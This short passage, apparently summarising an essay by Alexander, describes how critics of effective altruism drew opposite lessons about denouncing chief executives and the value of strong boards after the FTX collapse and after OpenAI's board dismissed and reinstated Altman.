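People who coordinate around one event can also settle on the wrong lesson. Alexander describes the criticism that the effective altruism movement received after two disasters. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, critics said people should denounce a deceptive chief executive early and that companies need strong boards. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back, they said nobody should accuse a chief executive without firm proof and that strong boards are dangerous. Anyone who fully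 adopted each lesson would have reversed their policy within about a year.
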